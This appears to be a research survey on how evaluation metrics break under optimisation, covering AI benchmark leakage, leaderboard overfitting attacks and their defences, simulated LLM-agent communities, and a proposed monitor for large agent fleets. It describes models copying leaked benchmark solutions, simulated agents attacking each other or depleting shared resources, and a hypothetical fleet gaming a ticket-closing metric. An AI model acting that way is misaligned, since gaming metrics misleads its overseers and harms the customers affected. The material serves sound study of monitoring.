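The ArenaHard win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, which looks like overfitting. The objection about different content applies here too, because a model could get better at answering open questions without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests. Many of the investigators worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, though they disclosed this and published their method.

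The Arena relies on new questions from visitors to resist overfitting, but 7.3% of the questions that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Companies with more models on the site collected more of the visitors' questions, so taking part in the test helped them prepare for the next round.

### Two coding tests withdrawn in 2026

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug fixes in public software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became a standard way to compare new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

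OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84% on the full benchmark, so the leading models were already near that limit.

The first sign of leakage was that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a detail that was not in the task but appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI then questioned models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Success on questions nobody should be able to answer is a useful warning sign, and detecting it requires no second test.

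OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, written a day after the recommendation, had already estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Its author had contacted the maintainers before then and received no reply.

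According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June 2026 because some models copied solutions from the software's edit history. When the firm switched to DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on its coding index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. OpenAI has not named a replacement.

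These withdrawals are good evidence that the tests had become unreliable, but they do not measure the size of the proxy gap. OpenAI audited the existing tasks for faults and leaks. Measuring how many points were false would require new, sound tasks of equal difficulty, like those Zhang and colleagues wrote for mathematics.

### How a crowd wears out a hidden test

Every published score reveals something about a test's answers, so keeping the questions secret does not protect the test forever. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that needs no skill at the task. Suppose a test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and the organiser reports each entry's exact score.

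1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. After 1,000 random entries, the majority vote should score about 61% on the hidden test, but it will still score 50% on new questions.

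One participant who makes ten entries can gain only about 1 point this way. If a hundred participants each make ten entries and share the results, they can gain 11 points. The group has then overoptimised the held-out measure itself, although each participant's contribution is almost harmless. In general, the false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of hidden answers.

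Participants rarely attack a test so deliberately, but ordinary trial and error can leak information in the same way. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

The NAEP programme avoided this problem in the 1990s by publishing very little. A school that received no NAEP score could not check whether a new method of preparation improved its result. But nobody could use NAEP to find out which schools had inflated their state scores, either.

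### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when an entry clearly beats the participant's previous best.

1. Choose a minimum improvement, such as 1 percentage point.
2. Score each new entry privately.
3. If it beats the previous best by more than the minimum, round the new score to the nearest multiple of that minimum and publish it.
4. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

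In the random-answer attack, most entries now get the same uninformative reply. A participant can also improve only a limited number of times, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

The guarantee covers any number of entries, even if the participant uses every reply to design the next one. With high probability, the error in the best published score is at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of answers in the test. For a test with 4,000 answers, going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises this limit by about 11%, while the false gain from the attack on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold.

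With 4,000 answers and 1,000 entries, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the error is below about 22 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In their experiments, a version that sets the minimum improvement automatically did better, keeping the error under attack within the range expected from chance. On the photo-quality contest, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method.

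Running a separate Ladder for each team assumes that nobody holds several accounts, and the protection weakens when accounts cooperate. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden answers needed grows in proportion to the number of cooperating accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead, which does not depend on who owns which account. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting under the Ladder when there are few hidden answers.

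The Ladder may also explain why researchers did so little damage to some shared tests. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a hidden test only to check whether a new method clearly beats their previous best are already roughly following the Ladder's rule.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a method for analysts who have their own training data and want to check their results on hidden data.

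1. Set a tolerance, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget for the number of times the method may reveal a disagreement.
2. For each question, such as a model's accuracy, calculate the answer on both the training data and the hidden data.
3. If the two answers differ by less than the tolerance, adjusted by a little random noise, return the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
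4. Otherwise, return the hidden answer with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden examples, provided that the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of the number of hidden examples. Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones with random labels, so no model could truly exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst who reused the hidden data in the ordinary way to select 500 variables would have reported an accuracy of over 63%, but Thresholdout prevented this overestimate.

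That experiment used less noise than the proof requires. The formula gives a requirement of about 17 million hidden examples, which few organisations could supply, to guarantee answers within 10 percentage points for 1,000 questions, with a budget of ten disagreements and 95% confidence.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies the method's limit on bad hypotheses as a weakness. The limit matters most when a crowd is chasing a metric, because many of the crowd's results will look good only on the data that everyone can see, and it would reach the limit quickly. That could be a warning, since whoever keeps the hidden data can see how fast the crowd is approaching the limit, even if no single participant contributes much.

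### Did the gap give a warning?

The school record suggests gradual deterioration. In the study of 12 states, the gaps between state and NAEP pass rates developed over 14 years and grew after federal pressure increased. The Texas comparisons alone could not have shown whether the change was gradual or sudden, because they used two NAEP results per subject and detecting a falling marginal gain takes at least three.

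AI benchmarks can become unreliable much faster. OpenAI decided to abandon SWE-bench Verified eighteen months after its release, and the models had learned some of the answers before anyone audited them. Without repeated scores on new tasks, nobody can tell whether the gap grew steadily or jumped when a new generation of models trained on leaked solutions.

In most of these cases, the gap showed a problem that already existed. Kentucky's teachers came closest to giving an early warning, but they were describing gains that had already happened. None of the studies used a widening gap to forecast a breakdown and then checked the forecast.

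## Have these signals been found in populations of AI agents?

Only one published study appears to have looked for critical slowing down in a population of language-model agents, and it found small differences in the expected direction. Other researchers have predicted a group's threshold from the behaviour of single agents, with more convincing results. None of this work used agents that were pursuing a metric that could break.

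### A community that can die out

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated community called CIVA. In its standard form, 25 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, share three factories that together can produce at most 25 units of resources a day. Each agent starts with 7 to 9 units, uses about one a day, and dies if it runs out. Every day the agents exchange messages and choose whether to work, explore or spend resources to create a new agent. They can also give resources away, propose merging two factories, or attack one another. A successful attack kills the victim and gives the attacker its resources.

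The researchers changed the agents' values by adding a short instruction to their prompts. For example, they told an agent "without benevolence" to ignore other people's needs and look after its own advantage. For the stability analysis, each agent had a 50% chance of receiving the instruction, and communities started with 3 to 33 agents.

The team used this range of starting sizes to estimate how fast a community of each size grows or shrinks on average. As in the fishery with a fixed catch, the average change was zero at two sizes, a stable one and a smaller unstable one. The gap between them, which Zhang and colleagues call the distance to a fold, is roughly the number of agents that a community can lose before it heads for collapse. They also calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of population size in the runs that did not collapse. The last column of the table shows the recovery time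 calculated from this autocorrelation, assuming that disturbances fade exponentially.

| Condition | Gap (agents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Time for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 days |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 days |
| Without power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 days |
| Without tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 days |

The two measures rank the four conditions in the same order, as the theory predicts. If the measures were unrelated, their rankings would match 1 time in 24. But both measures come from the same runs, so a quirk in those runs could affect both.

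The recovery times are also hard to believe. Runs across all the CIVA experiments lasted 46 days on average, too short to watch a disturbance halve over 99 days. Part of the autocorrelation probably comes from trends instead, such as a community growing from 3 agents towards 20, because the researchers describe subtracting an average but not a trend. The condition without tradition does not fit simple recovery either. With simple recovery, its autocorrelation of 0.958 after one day would fall to about 0.65 after ten, but the measured value was negative by then.

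The differences are also small. For each condition, the team drew 5,320 pairs of successive days from many short runs, which give less certainty than one long run. Even if each set were one unbroken record, the standard error of the baseline value would be about 0.002. The rise of 0.008 without benevolence would then be nearly three times the standard error of the difference, but the rise of 0.004 without power would be only 1.3 times that error.

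It is also unclear why a small community should collapse. A factory's output depends on its number of workers, n, through the factor 1/(1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6))), and the workers split the output equally. With these parameters, each worker's share shrinks with every extra worker, so production alone would give each survivor more to eat as the community shrinks. The lower threshold must come from how the agents behave, for instance from attacks, or from how the team estimated it.

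Most importantly, the study compares conditions rather than forecasting a collapse. The autocorrelations come from communities that survived, so they cannot show whether the signal rises before a community dies. In another experiment, which would suit that question better, the team gave the instruction to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of agents, with three runs at each level. Some outcomes changed abruptly between levels. Without benevolence, for example, the average population dropped sharply at around 25%. Zhang and colleagues report the autocorrelation only at 50%. Calculating it at more closely spaced levels would show whether it rises before the drop.

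CIVA repeated other parts of the study with a Mistral model and with 100 agents, and found similar population trends. But nobody rewarded the agents for raising the population, so its size was not a metric they were optimising. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI populations can slow down near a collapse, and it gives no evidence on whether slowing warns that a metric is about to break.

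### Fishing from one lake

Simulations in which agents harvest a shared resource come closer to group overoptimisation. The best known is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and in each round every agent privately chooses how much to take. The remaining fish then double, up to 100. The stock collapses if it falls below 5, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds. Each agent's metric is its own harvest, and the goal is to make the supply last.

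Five agents who each take 10 units a round can fish a full lake forever, because the 50 units they leave double to 100. If one of them takes 11 each round while the others still take 10, the stock falls to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38, and the lake is empty in the sixth round. An agent taking 11 units a round would not empty the lake if it were the only one fishing. Unlike in Manheim's Model 1.2, the agents can see the stock and everyone's past harvests, so they have the information they need to stop.

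*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarises tests from 2024 in which only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. The others failed mostly because they reasoned poorly about the long-term effects of their harvests. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which agents did better when they explicitly considered future consequences.

Slower recovery would give very little warning in this lake. Suppose a shock removes 5 units from a full lake while the agents keep their total catch fixed. With a catch of 45 or less, the lake is full again after one round. Recovery takes two rounds with a catch of 46 and three with 47, and with 48 the lake never recovers. So recovery doesn't slow until the catch is within 10% of the limit. The doubling rule contains no random shocks, so any fluctuations have to come from the agents. A full game also has only 12 observations, far too few for a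 rolling window.

A different harvesting rule makes the signal much more useful. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which every agent has an equal share of the stock. Cooperators take half of their share and defectors take all of it. If c is the fraction of agents who cooperate and s is the stock as a fraction of its maximum, a stock of cs/2 remains after the harvest. With the growth rule in that game, the next stock is

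(cs/2)(3 − cs)

Setting this equal to s gives a stable stock of 3/c − 2/c². Near that level, each round multiplies a small deviation by 2 − 1.5c.

| Agents cooperating | Stable stock | Total harvest per round | Share of a disturbance left after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.48 | 65% |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 95% |

Recovery slows steadily as cooperation falls towards two-thirds, the level at which the stock reaches zero. An observer might not need this slowing as a warning, because the stock and the harvest both shrink visibly well before then. Still, the contrast with GovSim shows that a simulation's rules can determine whether a warning is possible. A search for slowing in GovSim's records would probably find nothing, and that result would be weak evidence about AI agents in general.

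#### What the researchers measured

Nobody appears to have checked the stock records of these games for slower recovery, rising variance or rising autocorrelation. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports GovSim's five standard measures, which are survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage. Over-usage is the closest to a warning, since heavy fishing comes before a collapse, but the paper uses it to score completed runs.

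The more recent studies are mostly about how agents could govern themselves. One of them, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), also produces data that could be checked for these signals. Its simulation multiplies the stock left after each harvest by a random number between 1 and 3. If the agents take 40% of a full stock, there is a one-in-three chance that it won't refill completely. An analyst could measure how long the stock takes to recover from these shortfalls as the harvest grows.

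A warning would help only if the agents or their operators acted on it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote fishery rules as short programs and voted on them. When the fishery could no longer support everyone, the agents readily drafted rules that would save the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.

The energy reserve studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is probably the best place to look for a warning. It holds 60 kilowatt-hours and refills fastest when half full. The four households together need 11 kilowatt-hours from it each round, and the study sets this demand at 80%, 100%, 110% or 120% of the fastest possible refill. If the agents always drew their full demand, there would be a fold at 100%. At 80%, the reserve would be stable at about 43 kilowatt-hours, and 59% of a small disturbance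 would remain after each round, compared with all of it at 100%.

Each model played ten games of 24 rounds at each setting. Depletion appeared at 110%, so someone could use these games to check whether the reserve already fluctuated more at 100% than at 80%. The study instead measures the damage, such as how far the reserve fell below its most productive level and how much energy the households had to buy from the grid. The environment adds no random shocks, so again any fluctuations would come only from the agents' choices.

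Predicting depletion would require knowing how patient the agents are as well as how fast the reserve refills. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested households would do when demand was 20% too high. The reserve survived if each household valued the next round's service at 95% of the current round's, but not at 90%.

### Calculating a group's threshold from one agent

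An AI developer can put copies of the same agent in a thousand different situations, which a fishery manager cannot do with a fisher. If the developer knows how the agents respond, they can calculate the group's threshold before the group exists, without a long record of fluctuations.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this for opinions. In their main simulations, 50 copies of a model each hold one of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent sees the opinions of all the others and picks one to support. It has no memory of earlier steps. The group's opinion, m, is the fraction of agents holding the first opinion minus the fraction holding the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, this formula fitted the probability of choosing the first opinion in almost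 every case:

P(m) = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here β measures conformity, or how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures the agent's bias towards one opinion. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. When β is greater than 1 and the bias is weak enough, the group has two stable opinions and can get stuck in the one its agents are biased against.

The formula also implies a recovery rate, which the paper does not derive. If time is measured so that each agent answers once per unit on average, the group's opinion moves towards the average answer:

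dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m

At a stable opinion, the two terms on the right are equal. The slope of tanh(x) is 1 − tanh²(x), which at that point is 1 − m². A small deviation y therefore changes at the rate

dy/dt = −[1 − β(1 − m²)]y

So the recovery rate is 1 − β(1 − m²). It reaches zero at m² = 1 − 1/β, where De Marzo and colleagues calculate that the weaker of the two stable opinions disappears. A group near this boundary should recover slowly from small disturbances, as a fishery does near its limit.

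#### Adding stubborn agents

To push groups past the tipping point, the researchers added stubborn agents that never change their opinion. With z stubborn agents for every ordinary one, the ordinary agents influence one another less, and the recovery rate becomes 1 − β(1 − m²)/(1 + z). The table applies this formula to 50 ordinary agents with β = 2 and no bias. Most of them hold the first opinion while stubborn supporters of the second arrive. The last column gives the standard deviation of the ordinary agents' opinion, √((1 − m²)/(50 × recovery rate)).

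| Stubborn agents | Ordinary agents' opinion m | Recovery rate | Size of fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

When a tenth stubborn agent is added, the first opinion stops being stable and the group switches to the second. An alarm set to go off when the recovery rate falls to half its original value would go off at the eighth. With nine, the group could also switch by chance, because the level from which it cannot return is 0.52, about one standard deviation away.

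De Marzo and colleagues gradually changed the number of stubborn agents from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. Across all the models and opinions tested, groups switched close to the predicted thresholds on average. For some pairs of opinions, stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group were enough to switch it. The groups also showed hysteresis. On one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents shifted a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

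They did not measure slowing down, and they report no recovery times, variances or autocorrelations. At each level they let the group settle for 50 steps, then averaged its opinion over the next 25. If a step means one agent's answer, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent answered about once before the measurement began. With nine stubborn agents in the example above, one answer each would remove only about 20% of a deviation from equilibrium, so the measured opinion could lag behind the equilibrium. The code and data are public, so someone could calculate the variance, although 25 steps is a short record. A better test would hold the number of stubborn agents constant for much longer.

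The predictions also depend on the prompt wording and group size used to measure the agents. Rewording the prompt changed β and h enough to move some pairs of opinions across the boundary. In larger groups, conformity stayed the same or rose slightly while bias tended to weaken, so a threshold measured for 50 agents may be wrong for 500.

Larger groups are easier to predict in one respect, because chance matters less. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), populations became more predictable as their size increased from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 agents, and the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention approached the value predicted by mean-field theory. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fits a related model to agents that talk over a network. The model predicted the agents' opinions on new questions and in types of network it had not been fitted to.

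### Rising variance without a tipping point

One experiment with AI agents shows how variance could raise a false alarm. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) arranged copies of a small model in a square grid of up to 1,225 agents. Each agent repeatedly chose "yes" or "no" after seeing its four neighbours' answers. De Nobili then raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random.

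In all three models tested, fluctuations in the overall answer rose to a peak at some temperature. In a magnet, such a peak would suggest a critical point, where neighbours influence one another so strongly that changes spread across the whole system. De Nobili therefore estimated that influence from the agents' individual choices:

log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + Jk)

Here h is the agent's bias, J is its neighbours' influence, and k is the number of neighbours saying "yes" minus the number saying "no". The strongest influence was in a Llama model at the lowest temperature, where J was about 0.35 and h about 2.8. If all four neighbours say "no", k is −4 and the log-odds of "yes" are 2.8, so the agent would still say "yes" about 94% of the time.

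So the agents agreed mainly because they shared a bias. The fluctuations grew as higher temperatures weakened that bias, and De Nobili concludes that there was no true critical point. Someone who monitored only the variance could have mistaken this gradual change for an approaching tipping point. Autocorrelation, which rises when a system recovers more slowly, might have helped to tell the two apart, but De Nobili leaves it to future work.

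### Agents with different numbers of contacts

In the groups studied by De Marzo and colleagues, every agent sees every other agent. On a social network, some agents may have two contacts and others a hundred. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) found that this difference can make a prediction of the group's behaviour fail.

The researchers simulated 1,000 copies of a small Mistral model deciding whether to share a political post. They tested four posts, two about migration, one about defunding the police and one about gun rights. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start. Each of the others then learned how many of its contacts had shared it, and decided again whenever that number rose. Agents could not unshare a post. The researchers used two random networks, with an average of two or five contacts per agent,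 and a third network with a few hubs that had up to 155 contacts.

Before predicting anything, they measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it. This took 200 queries for each combination, or about two million queries per post. An agent gets a new chance to share each time another contact does, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

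1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For instance, if the probabilities of sharing at one, two and three sharing contacts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the chance of having shared after the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

A mean-field calculation then gives the size of the cascade. It starts with a guess at the probability that a contact will share, computes how likely an agent is to share as a result, and repeats this until the two probabilities agree.

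The calculation closely matched the full simulations on all three networks, including the fraction of agents that had to share a post at the start for it to spread suddenly to most agents. On the sparsest network, it correctly predicted that only the gun-rights post would spread suddenly, from about 1.6% of agents at the start to 73% at the end. The match was weaker for the post about the police, which spread somewhat earlier than predicted.

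#### Ignoring the number of contacts

An agent's probability of sharing a post depended on more than the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. The probability was at most 1% when 2 of 10 contacts had shared, but between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A model that uses only the fraction would predict the same probability in both cases.

To see how much this matters, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses over all the numbers of contacts that occurred in a network, counting each number once however many agents had it. In the network with hubs, only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but they made up 94% of the average. This made the average agent far too easily persuaded, so the calculation predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade. The correct response gave thresholds of 4% to 13%.

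The averaged model can also underestimate sharing. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared the gun-rights post, shared it 82% of the time, but the average response gave 45%. The averaged model therefore missed the large cascade on the sparsest network. For a safety monitor, missing a cascade would usually be worse than a false alarm.

Predictions also failed when they assumed that everyone responds like an agent with 155 contacts, much as a test in one large group would. Adjusting the averaged prediction for the shape of the network cannot correct the error either, because the error is not in fixed proportion to how strongly responses depend on the number of contacts. On the same network, that ratio differed by a factor of about two between posts.

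In the theory, each extra sharer leads to G more on average, and the network reaches its threshold as G approaches 1. Small cascades should become larger and last longer near that point, which is a possible warning signal, but Baumann and Starnini did not test it. The whole chain adds up to 1/(1 − G) sharers, which is 2 when G is 0.5 and 10 when G is 0.9. They use this result to explain why errors in the measured response matter most near the threshold.

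The agents in the study have no memory and see only the post and the two numbers, so a complete measurement of f(m, k) should predict their behaviour well. Agents that remember past events or read one another's arguments would be harder to measure. The study also covers only one model and one prompt.

### From opinions to metrics

A group that changes its opinion has not necessarily broken a metric. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. Their 100 pairs of opinions include pizza against pasta, where neither outcome harms anyone. Baumann and Starnini told their agents to maximise engagement but did not score engagement or compare it with a goal. These experiments show that a group's tipping point can be predicted from its members, at least for simple agents, but not that anyone can predict when a score will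 stop reflecting what it was meant to measure.

A researcher could test that with the energy reserve. Its agents see only their own circumstances and the current state of the reserve, so the researcher could measure how much one agent requests at each reserve level. Adding up four such responses would predict when the group starts to deplete the reserve and how slowly the reserve should recover before then. Comparing both predictions with full runs would test the two approaches together on a real case of group overoptimisation. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

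## How could a large population of AI agents be monitored for this?

Nobody appears to run a monitor designed to catch group overoptimisation among AI agents, but the signals in the earlier sections could be combined into one. The following example uses an imaginary company to show how.

The company uses 1,000 AI agents to answer customers' requests for help (tickets). Its goal is to solve customers' problems, and its metric is the share of tickets that the agents close within a day. An agent can close a ticket by answering it or by passing it to a shared team of human specialists, who can solve 1,000 tickets a day. Passing on hard tickets is useful at first, but it also raises an agent's score, so the agents gradually do it more often.

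Customers who have to wait write in again. For every ten tickets in the specialists' backlog, one more arrives each day. If the agents pass on L tickets a day, a backlog of B tickets changes at the rate

dB/dt = L + 0.1B − 1,000

At 950 tickets a day, a backlog below 500 shrinks and a larger one keeps growing. Above 1,000 a day, the backlog grows even if it starts at zero. Each agent passes on only about one ticket a day, so no single agent could cause this. The closing rate would keep rising while the backlog grew.

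### A monitor in seven steps

1. Choose what to measure and how often. Besides the metric, the company needs the shared variable that could fail, here the backlog. It should measure at least as often as the agents adjust, because slower measurement can hide overcorrection.
2. Record a baseline while the load is low. This covers each agent's usual behaviour as well as the group's. A baseline from a system already close to its limit would make danger look normal.
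3. Audit a random sample on a held-out measure. Staff could phone customers a week later and ask whether the problem was solved. If the usual share is 80%, about 500 calls in each period would reveal a fall of 5 points.
4. Follow the variance and autocorrelation of the backlog, and the correlation between agents.
5. Apply small test disturbances and time the recovery.
6. Set the alarm levels from the baseline. If the company checks three signals every week, and each exceeds its alarm level in 1% of quiet weeks, it should expect one or two false alarms a year.
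7. Decide in advance what each alarm triggers and who has the authority to act on it.

The fifth step is much easier with software than with fish. The company could hold back 100 tickets, release them together and time how long the extra backlog takes to clear. This disturbance would serve only as a measurement, unlike the small crashes that researchers proposed for the minority game.

| Tickets passed on per day | Days to clear 100 extra tickets |
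|---|---|
| 800 | 0.5 |
| 900 | 1.1 |
| 950 | 2.2 |
| 980 | 6.9 |

The company could also estimate the limit, as Wissel did for a harvested population. One divided by the clearing time falls almost in a straight line, and a line through the first two rows reaches zero at about 995 tickets a day, close to the true limit of 1,000. The tests have to stay small, because at 950 tickets a day, releasing more than 500 extra tickets would start the collapse the test was meant to predict.

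The right response depends on which signal changed.

| Signal | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery slows, autocorrelation nears 1 | The group is close to the limit of something it shares | Fewer agents, or a cap on what each may use |
| Autocorrelation falls well below zero | Agents are correcting the same error together | Smaller steps or staggered timing |
| Correlation between agents rises | Agents share a model, instructions or news | Staggered timing or a mix of models |
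| Proxy gap widens, recovery unchanged | The metric is a poor guide to the goal | A new metric |

Stopping every agent at once can itself do damage. If the company pauses all 1,000 agents for a day and they then pass on the 950 tickets they missed, the backlog will immediately exceed 500. The company should restart them a few at a time.

### Why correlation between agents matters

Suppose each agent's output varies from day to day with variance s², and every pair of agents has correlation ρ. The variance of the average over N agents is then

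s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the first. With 1,000 independent agents, the variance of the average is 0.001s². If ρ rises to only 0.01, the variance becomes 0.011s², about 11 times as large. Crowding multiplied the variance of the traders' combined orders in the same way.

| Number of agents | Increase in variance when ρ rises from 0 to 0.01 | Independent agents that would give the same variance |
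|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times | 9 |
| 100 | 2 times | 50 |
| 1,000 | 11 times | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 times | 100 |

With a correlation of 0.01 between agents, the average over a million agents is no steadier than the average over 100 independent ones. In the support company, suppose the number of tickets each agent passes on has a variance of 1, and the daily total averages 950. If the agents are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 32 and exceeds 1,000 on about 6% of days. If their correlation is 0.01, the standard deviation is 105 and the total exceeds 1,000 on about 32% of days.

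A correlation this small is almost impossible to see in any one pair of agents. With 50 daily observations, the correlation measured for a pair has a standard error of about 0.14. But the company can measure it for the whole group by calculating

R = N × (variance of the average) / (average variance of one agent)

R is 1 when the agents are independent and 11 when ρ is 0.01. Fifty independent observations are enough to estimate R to within about 20%, so a rise from 1 to 11 would be clear. R also helps show why variance is rising, because it increases when the agents become more correlated but stays the same if each agent becomes more erratic on its own.

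R is less informative when the agents are already correlated at the start, as they may well be if they all run on one model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a fleet of agents that share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build many products. They show that the shared model creates a minimum level of risk that remains however large the fleet grows, so keeping more copies in reserve does not remove it.

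If the correlation between agents, ρ, starts at 0.2, a rise to 0.21 increases the variance of their average by 5%. Detecting that increase at two standard errors would take about 3,200 independent observations, or nearly nine years of daily records. The same rise in ρ is hardest to detect in populations whose agents are already the most correlated. The company could reduce the problem by testing copies of the model separately on the same tickets to learn how much of the correlation comes from the model.

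A higher correlation can also have a harmless cause. If the company's website fails, all the agents will receive similar complaints on the same day. A comparison group would help, as the untouched lakes did in the nutrient experiments. The company could give 50 agents their own small specialist team and keep that team's load low. An event that affects all the agents would raise the correlation in both groups, while an overload of the main specialist team would raise it only among the other agents.

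### Which agents and variables to watch

Variance over time needs many measurements under steady conditions, which a fast-changing population may not provide. A spatial signal, such as the variance across all agents at noon today, needs only one snapshot of many parts of the system. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* (MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda, 2024) compared six such signals on 35 simulated networks, using models of ecosystems, epidemics, genes and a general system with two stable states. The best signal depended on the model and on how it approached its tipping point, so choosing the right one would have required knowing both in advance.

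Variance measured across agents at a single moment can mislead, partly because some differences between agents are permanent. An agent that handles billing may always pass on more tickets than one that resets passwords, and a snapshot mixes this difference with any new instability. In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) propose subtracting the baseline of each part of the network before calculating the variance.

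Suppose three agents normally pass on 2, 5 and 8 tickets a week, and later pass on 4, 5 and 6. The ordinary variance across them falls from 9 to 1, which looks like growing stability. But their changes from their own baselines are +2, 0 and −2, so the corrected variance, which is the variance of these changes, rises from 0 to 4.

Bandara and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated networks under ten sets of conditions. In eight of the ten, the corrected variance rose at an increasing rate before the tipping point in at least 85% of networks. A single snapshot of the network also gave a better warning than 200 measurements of one part over time. Watching a random 20% of the parts worked almost as well as watching them all, so a monitor could collect much less data. But every simulation ended in a tipping point, so the results can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

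Spatial variance also misses fluctuations that move every part of a system equally, which matters for AI agents. Masuda (2026) proves in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* that its expected value is the sum of one term from permanent differences and one from fluctuations, and that these shared fluctuations add nothing to either. In the example with 1,000 agents, raising the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.01 makes the variance of the average 11 times as large but lowers the expected variance across agents by 1%. A monitor therefore needs to track both variances. It also needs many agents to detect a weak correlation, because the same rise in ρ only doubles the variance of an average over 100 agents, so sampling 20% of the agents would save less here than in Bandara's simulations.

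#### Choosing a few agents

If the company can watch only a few agents closely, it should avoid ones that behave alike. *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes* (Masuda, Aihara and MacLaren, 2024) gives a formula for how much averaging improves a warning based on variance. With 100 measurements, the variance of one agent has a standard error of about 14%. By this formula, averaging the variances of five unrelated agents reduces the error to about 6%, but averaging those of five agents with a correlation of 0.9 reduces it only to 13%.

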